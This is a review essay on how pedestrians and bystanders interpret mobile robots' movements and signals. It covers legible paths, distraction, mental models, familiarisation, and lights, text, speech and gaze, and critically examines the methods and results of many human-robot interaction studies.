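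The fixed-side controller provides better evidence that the signal matters. Because its side was random, the robot and the person passed on the conventional side in only 51% of encounters, against 81% with the destination controller and 76% without a legibility term. Yet people accelerated less around the fixed-side robot than around either of the others, and the gap settled about a second earlier. A clear signal therefore worked better than no signal, even though it often pointed to the unconventional side. People did not rate the fixed-side robot as more competent, though, and one remarked that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". A robot that leaves the middle of a hallway early also frees up space, and the study cannot separate that benefit from the benefit of being readable.

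### Distracted pedestrians

The observer model can represent a distracted person. Goyal and colleagues write the multiplier from the doorway example as 1 ÷ λ, and treat λ (lambda) as a measure of inattention:

P(intention | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost ÷ λ)

As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain that the robot intends the goal its path serves most efficiently. As λ grows, she becomes less certain, until every goal seems equally likely. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 is the same as lowering the multiplier from 5 to 1, which reduced the observer's confidence in the correct doorway after the detour from 95% to 65%.

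More exaggeration can't fully make up for this. The doorways are 2 metres apart, so with λ at 1 the model's observer can be at most 88% sure of the robot's goal on any path, even when the robot is standing in the right-hand doorway. A real person who looked up from her phone and saw it there would have no doubt. A distracted person misses most of the path but interprets the rest normally, much like the observer with a blocked view whom Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled. λ is therefore a crude model of distraction, and the hallway studies did not vary it.

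In a second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 new participants listen to a passage through earbuds and answer multiple-choice questions about it on a phone while they walked. Each participant encountered three of the controllers: social momentum, the adaptive side and the one without a legibility term. The tasks did distract them. They walked more slowly than the undistracted people in the first study (0.96 metres per second against 1.11) and reported about twice the mental demand (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale).

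Participants' ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly. They accelerated less around both legible controllers than around the one without a legibility term, but the difference was significant only for social momentum. The gap settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 without a legibility term. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that legible movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones. Social momentum's advantage in acceleration seemed to grow with walking speed, from 0.12 metres per second squared among slower distracted walkers to 0.25 among faster ones, but the overall test for such an effect was not significant.

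So the benefit remained when people were distracted, even though they didn't report noticing it. The researchers suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. The "gap settled" times are weak support for this, because distracted people had longer times than attentive people with all three controllers. If the measure showed how soon people understand a robot, this would mean that distraction made them understand it sooner. Distracted people walked about 14% slower, which is too little to explain their longer times. More likely, they or the robot left more room.

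The distraction was also mild. The narrator spoke at only 90 words a minute, and 91% of participants answered every question correctly. Most importantly, participants knew that a robot would come towards them after every gong, whereas someone texting on a pavement may not know a robot is there.

A robot could instead look for people who are texting and give them more room. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (Tadano, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that recognises texting by a raised forearm and a lowered head. Twelve graduate students each walked towards it in a corridor 21 times, sometimes while texting. When the robot only predicted their paths, it moved much more smoothly than a basic version, but they rated it no higher. When it also adjusted its distance to their attention, they rated its predictability 4.48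 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.69 for the basic version, and gave it higher ratings for smoothness too.

The explanation offered is that people could see the attention-aware robot clearly giving way, but this is hard to reconcile with its settings. It kept a margin of 0.5 metres around distracted people and 0.3 metres around attentive ones, while the version that only predicted paths kept 0.5 metres around everyone. The attention-aware robot should therefore never have needed to swerve further than the other version, yet on average it swerved 5 centimetres further. It could also confuse people by changing its margin as soon as they started texting halfway down the corridor. Participants described its direction as unsteady or unclear.

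People who do look up may want to know whether the robot has seen them. Buisan, Compan and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Time-to-Collision Constraint and Head Gaze on Usability* that people passing a robot with a head look mainly at the head just before they pass. In a narrow corridor, the robot became significantly more usable only when it both took a more readable path and glanced at the person, but most delivery robots have no head.

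### How early should a robot move aside?

A robot can show that it has noticed someone by changing its path while the person is still far away. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot for apartment buildings that drives down the middle of a hallway and moves to the left, the customary side in Japan, when a person is 8 metres away. The researchers chose this distance after a pilot with ten people. At 6 metres the robot felt uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres some people found the movement confusing, perhaps because they didn't yet connect it with themselves. A robot that kept to the side from the start made some people anxious that it might suddenly move.

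In the main study, 42 employees of the company walked towards the robot in a mock hallway. They rated the early lane change as safer and smoother than stopping, slowing down or keeping a constant speed, with averages out of 7 of 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness. It didn't get them to the other end any faster. The lane change also gave people 20 centimetres more room, because the robot drove 45 centimetres from the wall instead of the 65 in the other conditions, so the earlier signal may not be the only reason for the higher ratings.

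At a blind corner, the early lane change had no clear advantage. The robot could not detect people early enough to react from a distance, and many participants barely noticed a difference between its behaviours. Some preferred a robot that did nothing special and let them step aside. Shiba and colleagues suggest trying lights or sound there. Pavements have many blind corners, such as at gateways and behind parked vans.

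### People who are less prepared

The people in these studies were not much like bystanders. Goyal and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists. Participants averaged 22 years old in the first study and 24 in the second, and they rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.7 and 3.4 out of 5. They were told what the robot was for, had a practice round with the robot standing still, and by the end of the first study had passed it 30 times. Other hallway studies have similar samples. The 32 volunteers in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) averaged 26 years old, and 20 of them were familiar with mobile robots.

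*I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024) tested a humanoid robot with unprepared shoppers in a store with aisles 75 centimetres wide. The robot estimated from a person's reactions whether she had understood that it was trying to get past, and changed its movements accordingly. Over six days and encounters with 50 customers, it got through 73.1% of the time, against 16.7% when it moved forward and then waited for people to make room. This is the strongest evidence here that readable movement works on people who are not expecting a robot. However, the success rate measures only whether the robot got through, and a customer who understands that it is trying to pass may still resent having to leave the shelf she was looking at.

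For people who cannot see a robot, a change in its path conveys almost nothing. Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 legally blind people aged 24 to 79, six of whom had experience of delivery robots. One man in San Francisco heard something through the traffic noise and hit it with his cane. He had to feel it to work out what it was, and he thought the robot was as confused as he was. A woman with low vision walked into a delivery robot because the sun was in her face. Others worried that a robot would break their cane, or that their guide dog would not know how to get around it. All 17 wanted robots to make a distinctive sound.

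Even with the best controller in the hallway studies, people did about three quarters of the work of avoiding a collision. Moving aside is easy for a student with nothing to carry, but much harder for someone with a walking frame. The Amazon warehouse workers have a rule that whoever can move more easily gets out of the way. Fraune and Knepper held focus groups with 24 workers, who wanted robots to follow this rule too and to give priority to people with the heaviest load, the worst view or the least mobility. Pavement robots don't always do so. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites a delivery robot that blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road.

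## How do bystanders form a picture of what a machine will do?

Before a pedestrian decides whether to step aside for a robot, she guesses what it is for, whether it has noticed her and how it will react. She builds this mental model from the robot's appearance, what it reminds her of, the few seconds she has watched it, how other people treat it, and what she remembers from news stories and films.

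Many bystanders never form a picture of what a machine will do. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in city streets, reports that for much of the time most passers-by didn't notice the robot, and that most of those who did notice it stared as they walked on. Designers therefore have only a passing look in which to convey what they want strangers to infer.

### Appearance and origin

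Scholtz and Bahrami asked 20 students how they thought they could interact with a robot dog before they touched it. Eleven expected it to respond to speech and ten to what it saw, and it did respond to both. Seven expected a remote control, four expected it to respond to touch or petting, and one thought it might use smell. Ten of the students then got a dog that talked, danced and waved instead of behaving like a dog. Students in this group asked how to make it act like a dog, and several tried commands such as "sit" and "fetch". They were frustrated that it wouldn't walk or follow the ball. But the resemblance to a real dog also made people more forgiving. When the speech recognition failed, students remarked that it was just like their dog at home.

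A machine's resemblance to something else helps bystanders predict its behavior only if they know that other thing. Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005), in *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, describe an earlier experiment in which people played a game for real money against a computer character and could cooperate with it or exploit it. They cooperated with a human-looking character as much as with a real person, but much less with one that looked like a dog, unless they owned a dog. A machine can also resemble more than one thing. Starship's delivery robot has lights like a car's, yet some drivers in Tallinn treated it as a pedestrian.

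Lee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people use a robot's origin to guess what it knows. Students in Hong Kong watched a video of a robot chatting with a researcher. Half saw it speak Cantonese and heard that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half saw it speak English and heard that it came from a university in New York. All the students then looked at photographs of 14 landmarks and estimated how likely the robot was to recognise each one. Sixty students took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

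| Who knows the landmark | First experiment: New York robot | First experiment: Hong Kong robot | Second experiment: New York robot | Second experiment: Hong Kong robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Only people in Hong Kong | 64% | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| Only people in New York | 58% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| Hardly anyone in either city | 34% | 48% | 49% | 56% |

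The students used what they knew about people, since they expected both robots to recognise famous places more often than obscure ones. They thought the New York robot was less likely than the other robot to recognise places that New Yorkers don't know, including places familiar to the students themselves, but no more likely to recognise New York landmarks. Perhaps they started from their own knowledge and assumed that a robot that seemed foreign would know less.

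The test statistics for the first experiment are consistent with a sample of about 30 people, half the reported number, so it is reassuring that the pattern reappeared in the second. Language and place of manufacture always changed together, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The participants were students recruited to watch a video rather than actual bystanders, but they did watch a robot deal with somebody else, which is how many bystanders first see one.

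More recent work on appearance has mostly asked how robots make people feel. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of AI-generated images of the same Seoul street and asked which looked safer. They did not ask what people expected the robots to do next. Respondents chose a street with a delivery robot over an empty one in 59% of comparisons, but a street with a humanoid over an empty one in only 28%. Both figures were higher at night. Respondents had read beforehand that the delivery robot carried parcels and the humanoid patrolled for security, so they were judging the robots' jobs as well as their appearance.

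Simulated bystanders are a poor replacement for the missing real ones. Jang and colleagues also gave the task to two AI models, which answered as 500 invented Koreans. When the choice was between the two robots, people picked the humanoid in 24% of comparisons, while the models, using personas of matching age and gender, picked it in 4% and 7%.

### The first few seconds of behaviour

Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, studied people they had not recruited or briefed. They put two wheeled rubbish bins, one for recycling and one for landfill, on a plaza in Manhattan for a total of ten hours. Two researchers sat nearby and steered the bins with joysticks, and no sign explained them. The researchers counted 274 encounters in the video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups who had interacted with a bin. Anyone who waved a bin over to throw something away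 briefly became its user, but still had to work out what it was, just as a bystander would.

Some people first had to decide whether the bin was moving by itself, and one thought the breeze was moving it. Once they had decided it was moving on purpose, people found meaning in nearly everything it did. They interpreted a wobble caused by uneven ground as a "yes". A girl who had just thrown something in thought a technical delay meant the bin was refusing. When one bin got stuck and the other bumped it free, an onlooker asked whether they were fighting.

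People also disagreed about whether the bins wanted anything from them, even when they had watched the same sort of movement. One man assumed that a bin was making its own rounds, so he looked at his phone until it came past and then tossed his rubbish in. Another thought that the bins came to people to ask for rubbish, so he waved his rubbish to get a bin's attention and wondered whether it had seen him.

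Onlookers also learned from each other. While the girl who had asked about the fight was still watching, a woman who had used a bin before said that it was a trash can and asked it aloud whether she could put something in. The bin rolled closer, and she said that this meant yes. Bu and colleagues think she was demonstrating the steps for the girl. The demonstration was a good lesson in how to use the bin, but anyone listening could have wrongly concluded that it understood speech, when a hidden person had decided to drive it forward.

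Interviewees compared the bins to a dog, to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and to the film robots Wall-E and R2-D2. The interviews don't show how much such comparisons affect what people expect a robot to do, because the interviewers asked for impressions and did not test predictions. News reports can change behaviour more directly, as local stories about people helping stuck robots did in Tallinn.

People in Manhattan asked strangers who owned the bins and what would happen to the video, and 14 people raised privacy concerns. Much of what people wanted to know was unrelated to how the bins would move next. A French couple suspected a prank and played along. People's beliefs about who had sent the bins, and why, were part of their picture of the bins and affected how they treated them.

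Abe and Colombino (2024) filmed encounters with delivery robots in an office building and argue that people often do not treat robots as they treat other strangers. People may seem to respond to a robot as a social being, as those who thanked the bins did. But incidental encounters with robots involve very little of the mutual acknowledgement that two strangers exchange in a corridor.

### What has the robot noticed?

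A pedestrian can see another person's eyes and knows roughly what eyes can do, but she may not know where a robot's sensors point or what they pick up. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), argue that this makes robots unusually hard to explain. To understand why a robot did something, people have to judge what it knows about its surroundings, and most of them don't understand how it perceives.

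*Do You See what I See* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports experiments adapted from a test that psychologists use with children. The 155 participants, in their mid-twenties on average, watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, sitting behind two baskets. Someone put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other. A voice then asked Pepper where the ball was. An eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants looked at before it pointed, which showed where they expected the robot to believe the ball was.

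When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm expected Pepper to point to the old basket, as a human who had missed the switch would. When it was transparent, 6 of 10 expected Pepper to point to the new basket, which is no better than chance. So people were fairly sure that a robot can't see through an opaque curtain, but not that it can see through a transparent one.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assume robots perceive the world as humans do. The opaque curtain is weak evidence for this, because someone who thinks of Pepper as a camera on wheels would make the same prediction. A further experiment used baskets that made distinctive noises to test whether people expected Pepper to hear the switch. The results section reports that all eight usable looks went to the arm that would mean Pepper had heard nothing, but the discussion concludes that people thought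 it had heard the switch. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the experiment can't be used as evidence for or against their conclusion.

Telling people about the robot's senses had no clear overall benefit. Before each of three videos, 32 people read a short statement, for example that the robot could see through things opaque to humans, while 33 others read nothing. The informed group's looks were correct 63% of the time and the other group's 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the opaque curtain alone, the difference was 42 percentage points and statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that such briefings may be of limited value, but with only 74 usable looks in total, their study could easily have missed a real improvement of 19 points.

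Watching the robot worked better. People from the first experiment watched a Pepper that broke the human pattern, either by finding the ball despite the opaque curtain or by missing the switch despite the transparent one. At first, 26% of their looks were correct. This rose to 64% after they had seen the robot answer once, and was between 69% and 75% in the next three rounds. One clear demonstration therefore produced most of the improvement. Pedestrians rarely see such a clear demonstration on the street, because they can't tell whether a robot that slowed down had noticed them, a dog or a kerb.

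### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and goals

When people guess where Pepper thinks the ball is, they take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat the machine as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. Someone who supposes that it "wants" to recharge and "knows" that the dock is in the kitchen can predict its route, and will move a bin blocking the dock.

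People seem to readily infer mental states when they explain a robot's behavior (De Graaf and Malle, 2019, *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*). This doesn't mean they think the robot has a mind. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, in Dennett's account, a person can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking those beliefs really exist.

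The main argument for the stance is that it requires little information. A pedestrian who knows nothing about the software of a box on wheels, but knows that it is delivering groceries, can expect it to go round a lamp post and carry on. The observer in Dragan's legibility formulas needs even less, because she ascribes to the robot a goal but no beliefs. Datteri points out that this is possible in general, since we can say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm without supposing that it wants to.

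The stance misleads when a person attributes the wrong beliefs or goals to the machine. The drivers in Tallinn were right that the robot's goal was to cross the road, but wrong to expect it to go first.

*Why robots should be technical* (2021) argues that designers encourage this sort of mistake when they make robots imitate people. A human-like robot may be more pleasant to deal with, but the resemblance may also make people worse at anticipating what it can do. The paper proposes teaching people some of the technical concepts behind the robot. On the Manhattan plaza, several people suggested giving the bins eyes. The bins' cameras recorded in every direction, so eyes on the front would have wrongly suggested a blind side.

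A defender of the stance can reply that passers-by have no time to learn how a robot works and will guess at its goals and beliefs whatever it looks like. Pepper's viewers also predicted it much better once they had seen what it could perceive, which suggests that their reasoning was sound and only their starting assumption was wrong. But they may just have learned a rule about where it pointed, without thinking about its beliefs. The critics still have a good point that if people are going to guess anyway, designers shouldn't add features that suggest abilities the robot lacks.

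Datteri (2026) raises a different objection, this one to the experiments. Most of them show people pictures of a robot and ask whether a mental or a mechanical description fits better. That measures whether people ascribe mental states to the robot, but predicting its behaviour also requires an assumption about how it acts on those states. A pedestrian may believe that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her but stay on the kerb because she expects it to act irrationally. Dennett never defined rationality precisely, so even someone who fully adopts his intentional stance may not get a definite prediction from it.

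Datteri also separates explaining from predicting. Someone explaining an action already knows what happened and can choose beliefs and goals to fit, which is how a rescue on the plaza could look like a fight. People can do this for almost any movement, so their ease in explaining robots is poor evidence that they can predict them. Thellman and Ziemke's experiments are among the few that tested prediction, and they used recruits and videos. Neither Thellman and Ziemke nor Bu and colleagues asked passers-by in the street to predict a robot's next action and then checked the answers.

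### Learning from repeated exposure

A colleague who works beside a robot every day can correct a bad first guess about what it will do. In her thesis, Dragan tested how much people learn from what she calls familiarisation, which means showing them how a robot moves in different situations. She recruited 25 people online and gave them six situations in which HERB, the two-armed robot, had to reach for a bottle on a table. For each situation, they imagined the movement, watched three videos and picked the one that matched. They then watched 13 examples of HERB's real movements, with instructions to learn from them, and took the test again.

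Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three videos. People did best, at 84%, in situations they had seen in the examples. They didn't improve when the bottle stood at the edge of the range, in places the examples had left out. Dragan had made the task easy to learn by using one type of movement, ordering the examples by difficulty and giving people a session of about 50 minutes. She expects familiarisation to have similar limits outside the laboratory.

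Dragan repeated the study with a less natural movement, in which HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy was 34% before the examples, about what guessing would give, and 48% afterwards. When one of the choices was the more natural movement, more people still picked that (48%) than the one they had just watched (43%). Showing other groups 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't help. The group that saw 29 did worse than the others, though she cautions that this drop might be due to chance.

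People who had studied 13 examples of the unnatural movement were still less accurate than people who had never seen the natural one before. A designer whose robot moves oddly therefore can't count on strangers getting used to it, especially if they see it only once.

People who pass the same robot on the same corner every morning see the same situation repeatedly, the condition in which Dragan's participants did best, but nobody tells them to study it. There is little evidence about them because long studies tend to follow users. *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, by Rueben, Klow and colleagues, for example, is a long field study of how users came to understand what a robot could perceive and which rules it followed. Research on acceptance has a similar gap. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, notes that the usual models assume someone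 who intends to use the technology.

Getting used to a robot can also make people careless. In Dragan's last experiment on familiarisation, 16 local people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching examples of its movements, they stood 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were too close to be safe. The increase in people standing too close narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). Dragan suggests that a less predictable robot might sometimes be safer, because people would keep their distance.

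## Do untrained people understand lights, text and sound on robots?

A designer can't rely on strangers getting used to a robot's movements, so many robots also give explicit signals. A delivery robot about to turn left could blink an orange light, show an arrow or announce the turn aloud. Whether such a signal helps a pedestrian depends on what she already knows and what she can see and hear.

| Channel | Example | What the receiver needs |
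|---|---|---|
| Lights | An orange light blinks on the robot's left | A clear view, and knowledge of the code |
| Arrows and icons | A screen shows an arrow | A clear view from fairly close, and familiarity with the icon |
| Text | A screen shows "turning left" | The same view, the ability to read, and the language |
| Speech | A loudspeaker plays "turning left" | Hearing, the language, and enough quiet |
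| Other sounds | A chime or beep | Hearing, enough quiet, and knowledge of the code |
| Gaze | A head turns left | A view of the robot's front |
| Projection | An arrow appears on the ground ahead | A view of the ground, in light that doesn't wash the arrow out |
| Posture | A four-legged robot leans left | A view of the body, and some idea of how it normally moves |

People turn their heads and lean without meaning to communicate anything, so gaze and posture are normally implicit cues. But a robot with cameras on every side can see where it is going without turning its head, so if it has a head that turns, it is there for people to watch.

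*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 examples of robots communicating something about their movements. It sorted them into four types: the robot's next movement, a call for attention, the robot's current state, and an instruction to the person. A passer-by has to work out which type a signal is before she can use it. A flashing orange light could mean that the robot is about to turn, that it needs help, that it has broken down, or that she should move over.

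### Comparing the channels on one robot

Most experiments test one or two channels, and each experiment uses a different robot. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared four channels on one robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. They made 78 video clips, each about ten seconds long, of Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. In some clips Spot gave no signal. In others it leaned, crouched or moved a limb; lit directional lights; displayed a short text; or played the same words aloud. Some clips combined signals.

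The researchers recruited 210 people online and showed each ten clips. After each clip, participants chose the robot's next action from six options, including "other". Each time, they also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

Without a signal, people chose correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among six options. Body movement raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. All four improvements were statistically significant. Trust was highest with text and speech, but those differences were not significant.

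These figures probably overstate how well untrained people understand the lights and body movements. Before the clips, participants saw a diagram that introduced the robot and its signals, followed by an example question. A pedestrian, who gets no diagram, is less likely to know what a light means but can still read "TURNING LEFT".

The text had its own advantages, because the researchers enlarged the display so that it was visible in every clip, and "TURNING LEFT" closely matches one of the answers that participants could choose. The 88% of answers that were correct therefore partly reflects people's ability to read. It is more surprising that 12% were wrong, which ambiguity in some of the other texts may explain. "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING" was supposed to show that the robot would let someone cross, but it could also be read as a warning or the name of a place.

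### Lights without an explanation

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested signals without explaining them first. The robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights, and in half of the trials NAO, a small humanoid robot, sat on top. To announce a left turn, the base swept a yellow light along the strip, like a car's indicator. NAO looked left, pointed left and said "Turning left." People recognized the light as announcing a turn in 33% of answers, compared with 77% for NAO.

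The researchers ran the test online with 97 people and repeated it with 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. Across all messages, the share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, with a larger drop for the lights than for NAO. Part of the drop may be because people online could replay the videos. The messages were still easier to understand in the museum than they would be on a street, because visitors stood in an enclosed area, heard a tone before each message, and knew that the study was about how robots communicate.

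Red was an exception. When the base pulsed red, 77% of answers identified an error, compared with 91% when NAO shook its head, crossed its arms and said that something had gone wrong. Schreiter and colleagues attribute this to the convention, learned early in life, that red means a warning or a fault. The yellow light also followed a convention, that of turn signals on cars, but most people didn't connect it with turning when it was on a robot.

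People seem to have relied heavily on speech to understand NAO. In one test, NAO pointed at an obstacle blocking the robot. With speech, 54% of people said that the robot was reporting an error, compared with 28% without speech and 77% with only a red light. This doesn't necessarily mean that the light was clearer than speech, because NAO was asking people to clear the way, so someone who answered that it was trying to get attention had also understood it reasonably well.

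### Turn lights in a hallway

In both of these studies people watched the robot and answered questions. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) had people walk towards one. The researchers built a hallway 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, put a robot at one end and a participant at the other, and told the participant to walk to the far end. The robot drove down the middle, blinked yellow lights on its left side when the person was 7 metres away, and moved to that side at 2.75 metres, which was too late to help anyone who had ignored the lights.

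The researchers had expected people to understand the lights immediately from their experience of driving. In a pilot with 13 people, some thought the lights showed where the robot would go, but others thought they showed which way to go themselves. People would move to opposite sides of the hallway depending on which interpretation they followed.

For the main experiment, the researchers added what they call a passive demonstration. In half of the trials, the robot also changed lanes once at the far end of the hallway, well before it came near the participant. Nobody pointed this out or explained it. They recruited 47 people aged 18 to 38 from the University of Texas at Austin and analysed data from 40 of them, ten in each group. They counted a conflict whenever the robot and the participant ended up in the same lane, stopped in front of each other, or avoided this only because the participant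 made a hasty correction.

| | Robot without lights | Robot with lights |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 10 conflicts in 10 encounters | 9 in 10 |
| Demonstration | 7 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

Lights prevented almost no conflicts when people had never seen them used. After people had seen them used once, conflicts fell to two in ten. Fernandez and colleagues caution that the demonstration made the robot's path curvier, which may itself have affected people. The curvier path could explain why conflicts fell from ten to seven among people who saw no lights, but not the difference between seven and two, because both of those groups saw it.

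One demonstration also taught people most of what they learned about Pepper's eyesight. The groups here were small, however, and the robot always moved to the side that people in the pilot had preferred, which made conflicts as likely as possible. Participants also needed the lesson only seconds after receiving it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered it the next day.

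*Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, points out that, in practice, the robot has to recognise that it is meeting someone new and needs a chance to demonstrate the signal before the signal matters. A delivery robot on a long, straight pavement could weave a little while it is still far away, but it would not have that chance at a gateway or a blind corner.

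Car-style lights did better in a survey reported in *Intention Indication for Human Aware Robot Navigation* (Palinko, Ramirez and colleagues, 2020). Thirty people recruited online watched videos of a wheeled robot stopping at a hallway junction. Most correctly predicted its turn from blinking yellow lights. They did worse with a new signal in which the lights ran round in the direction of the turn, and many expected the robot to go straight on. Perhaps the rotating lights reminded them of the general warning lights on heavy machinery.

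The survey made blinking lights easier to understand than the hallway did. The robot stood at a junction, where a turn is likely. It had white lights in front and red ones behind, like a car, and all but one of the participants had a driving licence. Asking which way the robot would turn also told participants that the lights were about the robot's route, not their own.

Text can be just as unclear about whom it concerns. Kannan, Lee and Min (2021), in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, showed animations of a delivery robot to people mostly connected with Purdue University and analysed 147 responses. When the robot displayed "STOP", participants took it as an order to the pedestrian, although it was meant to announce the robot's own next action. They preferred the version with the word "ROBOT" added. Some suggested the "-ing" form of the verb, which also shows who is acting.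 For turns, their favourite of the eight designs was a plain arrow.

Kannan and colleagues explained each situation before asking how clearly each design expressed it, so they measured which designs people approve of once they know what each is meant to express. Most respondents had encountered delivery robots before, because some were operating on campus.

### A head that looks where the robot is going

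Hart and colleagues wanted a signal that people would understand without a demonstration. They began by testing how much people rely on each other's gaze. Two of the researchers walked towards other people in a busy university hallway, looking either where they were going or the opposite way, while a third recorded 116 encounters. People bumped, brushed or had to shift out of each other's way in 30% of encounters when the researcher looked where she was going, and in 49% when she looked the opposite way. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .045), and the researcher recording the encounters knew what the study was about.

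Hart and colleagues then put a screen on the robot showing an animated head that turned towards the side the robot was about to take. In the same kind of hallway as before, 8 of the 16 people who met this robot came into conflict with it, compared with all 11 people who met a robot with turn lights. They conclude that people apply what they know about other people's gaze to the robot.

However, the comparison put the lights at a disadvantage. This time the robot detected people less reliably, so it signalled when they were 4 metres away instead of 7, and still changed lanes at 2.75 metres. If it drove at 0.75 metres per second, as in the first study, and people walked at about 1.1, they had roughly 0.7 seconds to notice the signal and act on it, compared with 2.3 seconds before. The lights could blink only once or twice in that time. The head was at a disadvantage too, because it needed 1.5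 seconds to finish turning.

The researchers also removed the screen when they tested the lights. A large face may draw more attention to a robot wherever it is looking. Testing a robot with both turn lights and a head that stared straight ahead would have checked this. Even if gaze is the better cue, it works only for people in front of the robot. As Palinko and colleagues note, people beside or behind a robot also want to know where it is going, and lights can be visible to them.

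### Signals that agree and signals that conflict

Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second, matching signal did not increase accuracy for any of the explicit channels, though it did make people somewhat more confident. Their confidence averaged about 6.1 out of 7 when both signals were explicit. Palinko and colleagues got a similar result when their robot turned its whole body about 30 degrees before stopping. Nearly everyone predicted the turn from that movement, and adding lights made no difference.

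Adding a second signal can make a robot harder to understand. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) showed 315 people over 65 a robot cat that communicated with icons on its collar and with cat noises. The participants imagined the cat as a pet in their own home, so they weren't in the position of bystanders. In the median situation, they identified the intended meaning 70% of the time from the icon alone, 62% from the icon and sound together, and 41% from the sound alone. When the cat reminded them to take their medicine, adding three meows to a picture of pills reduced accuracy from 85% to 62%. Sound was clearer when the cat purred while someone stroked it, as real cats do.

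A second signal may still be useful on a robot. In the studies by Cohen and Palinko, everyone could see the robot throughout, so a second signal had little to add, and the average results couldn't show its benefit to people who miss the first. People on a street often miss signals. Chi and colleagues describe redundancy as a basic principle of accessible design, because someone who can't see the icon may still hear the sound.

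Cohen and colleagues also made signals contradict each other, for instance by displaying a right turn while the robot's body leaned left. Participants were less confident than when the signals agreed, and their confidence dropped more when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals disagreed. But they were no less confident than with no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. The researchers had expected contradictions to reduce confidence and trust more. However, participants were watching a video and didn't have to choose which signal to believe before stepping in front of the robot.

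### Confidence without understanding

People who saw Spot give no signal answered correctly about 14% of the time, but rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When the robot used body movement, people were right three times as often but significantly less confident, at about 4.2. One possible explanation is that people who see nothing unusual feel fairly sure that the robot will carry on as before. Those who see it lean or crouch may expect a change without knowing what it will be.

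This matters for safety because a pedestrian who is wrong but fairly confident may walk into the robot's path, while one who is unsure can wait. A good signal would therefore have to correct people's unfounded confidence as well as inform them. Body movement may help correct that confidence even when people misread it.

*See What I Mean?* (Ebisu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. The researchers recruited 37 passers-by in a university atrium. Each person steered a small Cozmo robot through a maze whose walls only the robot could detect, while its screen showed suggested directions and reactions as icons or cartoon eyes. One group saw animated displays and the other saw still ones. Because they steered the robot, the participants were operators rather than bystanders.

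Afterwards, participants wrote down what they thought each display meant, and graders scored the answers from 0 to 2. Still icons averaged 1.40 and animated icons 1.32, while both kinds of eyes scored below 0.9. Eyes can show a direction, but they are evidently worse than icons at showing that the robot has hit a wall. Yet people trusted the robot with animated displays more than the one with still displays (7.9 against 6.1) and were more satisfied with it.

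How well people thought they understood the displays did not correlate significantly with how well they actually understood them, but the sample was too small to settle the question. Judging from the printed statistics, the groups had 23 and 14 people, and the correlation of 0.49 for still eyes might have been significant with more participants. Even so, this result and Cohen's give designers a good reason to test what people think a signal means instead of asking whether they find it clear.

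### Language, disability and noise

Text and speech did best in the comparison on Spot, but they work only for people who know the language. Several of Kannan's respondents worried about small children and people who can't read or don't know English. Arrows avoid this problem, and robots can also project them on the ground. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) describes an earlier hallway experiment in which people could usually tell quickly from the projected arrows where a robot was going. Kannan and colleagues doubt that projection suits delivery robots, because outdoor light keeps changing and other things get in the way.

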